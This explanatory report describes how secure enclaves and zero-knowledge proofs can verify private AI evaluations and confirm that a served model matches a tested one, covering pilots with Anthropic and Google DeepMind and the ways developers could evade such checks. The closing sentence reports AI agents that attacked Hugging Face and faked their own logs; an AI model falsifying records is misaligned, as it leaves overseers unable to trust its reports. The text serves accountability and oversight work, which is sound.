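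But secret tests are harder to criticize, because outsiders can't tell whether the questions are too easy or the grading is unfair. South and colleagues point out that a score on an entirely private test means nothing by itself. They suggest publishing the test's fingerprint, so that readers can at least check that successive models were given the same test. An evaluator could also publish questions after retiring them.

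Zero-knowledge proofs don't keep the evaluator's test questions secret from the developer, because the developer needs the questions to produce the proof. If the developer committed to its weights before seeing the test, it couldn't train that model on the questions, but it could still use them to train its next model. Keeping both the weights and the test secret usually requires secure hardware.

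### How secure hardware runs a test

A secure enclave is a protected computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip, which the chip uses to sign records. It also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. A test then works like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software that will run the test. Each can calculate its fingerprint from the source code.
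2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer. The chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the list.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprints with the ones they expect. Each also supplies a fresh random number for the signed record, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
4. If everything matches, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted test.
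5. The enclave runs the test, signs the result together with the fingerprints of the model and the test, and shuts down.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Attestable Audits* with Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and 500 questions from each of three public tests. Their Amazon enclaves had no GPU. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on the same number of unprotected processor cores and 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU.

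NVIDIA's H100, a GPU designed for AI, can run as part of an enclave and avoids most of this slowdown. NVIDIA says the slowdown is less than 5%, but the pilots described below did not report their own measurements. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends secure hardware where the parties trust the chip, and zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where they want to rely only on cryptography.

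### Tests with Anthropic and Google

The nonprofit OpenMined, which develops software for such tests, ran a first pilot in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, instead of an Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset instead of a secret test. The process took 28 minutes, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing what to run.

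In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a developer's own closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute tested it separately with its own questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

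The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. In principle, they should be able to inspect all the software, or at least confirm that any hidden parts can't send data out of the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that rewriting Google's code to allow this would have been too much work, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without it. Outsiders also can't rebuild exact copies of the operating system, and Google's services sign and verify the record of what the enclave was running.

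An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. In this test, the cloud provider and the developer were both part of Google. The arrangement protects well against questions accidentally ending up in training data, but less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. The paper reports no scores, so it shows that the procedure can work but adds nothing to what the public knows about the model's safety.

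Google describes the model as "frontier class", which is an overstatement for a model that ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs for the weights alone. Trask and colleagues name secure clusters of many GPUs as the next step. The 2024 pilot had already identified the risk that the timing of messages between GPUs in such clusters could leak details of the model.

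Legal work and reviews may delay such tests more than the chips do, since reaching agreement took the most effort in both pilots. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and plans to use the results to develop voluntary standards.

### A regulator checks the model in service

Suppose that an evaluator tested a model in March and found harmful answers to 2 of 1,000 questions. In June, a regulator wants to know whether customers are using the same model. Under the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the check would work as follows:

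1. In March, the enclave signs a record with the model's fingerprint, 7f3a, the test's fingerprint and the result. (A real fingerprint would be much longer.) The record goes into a public log.
2. At release, the developer also runs its customer service in enclaves. Each one takes a fingerprint of the weights it receives, and stops if it isn't 7f3a.
3. In June, the regulator opens an ordinary account and sends a question. The service returns an answer and a signed record that links the question, the answer and 7f3a.
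4. The regulator checks the signature, the fingerprint of the enclave's software and the model's fingerprint in the March record.

If everything matches, the March model produced that answer. The enclave would have stopped if the developer had switched to a cheaper model, and an ordinary computer could not have produced the signature.

A developer that doesn't use enclaves could answer challenges with zero-knowledge proofs, as South and colleagues propose. The regulator saves some answers and later asks for proof that the weights behind 7f3a produced them. If one answer in ten secretly comes from another model, 30 randomly chosen challenges have a 96% chance of including at least one of them, and the developer can't produce a proof for it. Statistical identity tests need many more answers and can wrongly flag legitimate settings as a swapped model. Zero-knowledge proofs, however, require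 the developer to record every setting and random choice, because the same weights can give different answers on different chips. *Sable* avoids these differences between chips by fixing how the calculation rounds every number.

A legitimate update would also fail the check, because any further training changes the fingerprint completely, whether it corrects a spelling habit or adds a dangerous skill. Schnabl and colleagues let an enclave sign a record that one version is a compressed copy of another. The record proves where the copy came from, but not that it behaves the same way. In their experiment, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model, though part of the gap came from a difference in how much text the two could take in.

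### What a valid proof leaves open

The regulator also needs to know what the fingerprint covers. A fingerprint of the weights alone couldn't distinguish Claude Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, so the commitment should include the system prompt and the filters. Even then, the regulator has checked only the answers to its own questions. A developer that recognized the regulator's account could use the March model for those questions and a different one for everybody else, unless customers' software also checked the signatures. A developer could also run a more dangerous model internally without any enclave.

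A genuine score can also be misleading. One developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best result. It could have supplied a valid proof for that result. A developer that knows the questions in advance can train on them before it commits to the weights, and one that chooses the test can pick easy questions. The proof doesn't establish that the test measures danger, or that the model performed as well as it could.

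The proof may not cover grading either. A program can mark multiple-choice answers inside an enclave, but people often have to judge whether a longer answer is harmful. In Google's pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers themselves, so any score would have depended on their judgement as well as the hardware.

The hardware may have flaws. Researchers have broken the protection of several enclaves, for example by observing a chip's activity from outside or by making it confuse two areas of memory. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret could sign false records. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. But this puts the weights and questions on more machines, and a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

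None of these techniques can show that a company's records were accurate when they were written. OpenAI could publish a fingerprint of its logs every night, and investigators would know if anyone edited them later. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their logs as they worked, so the fingerprint would have matched the false record.
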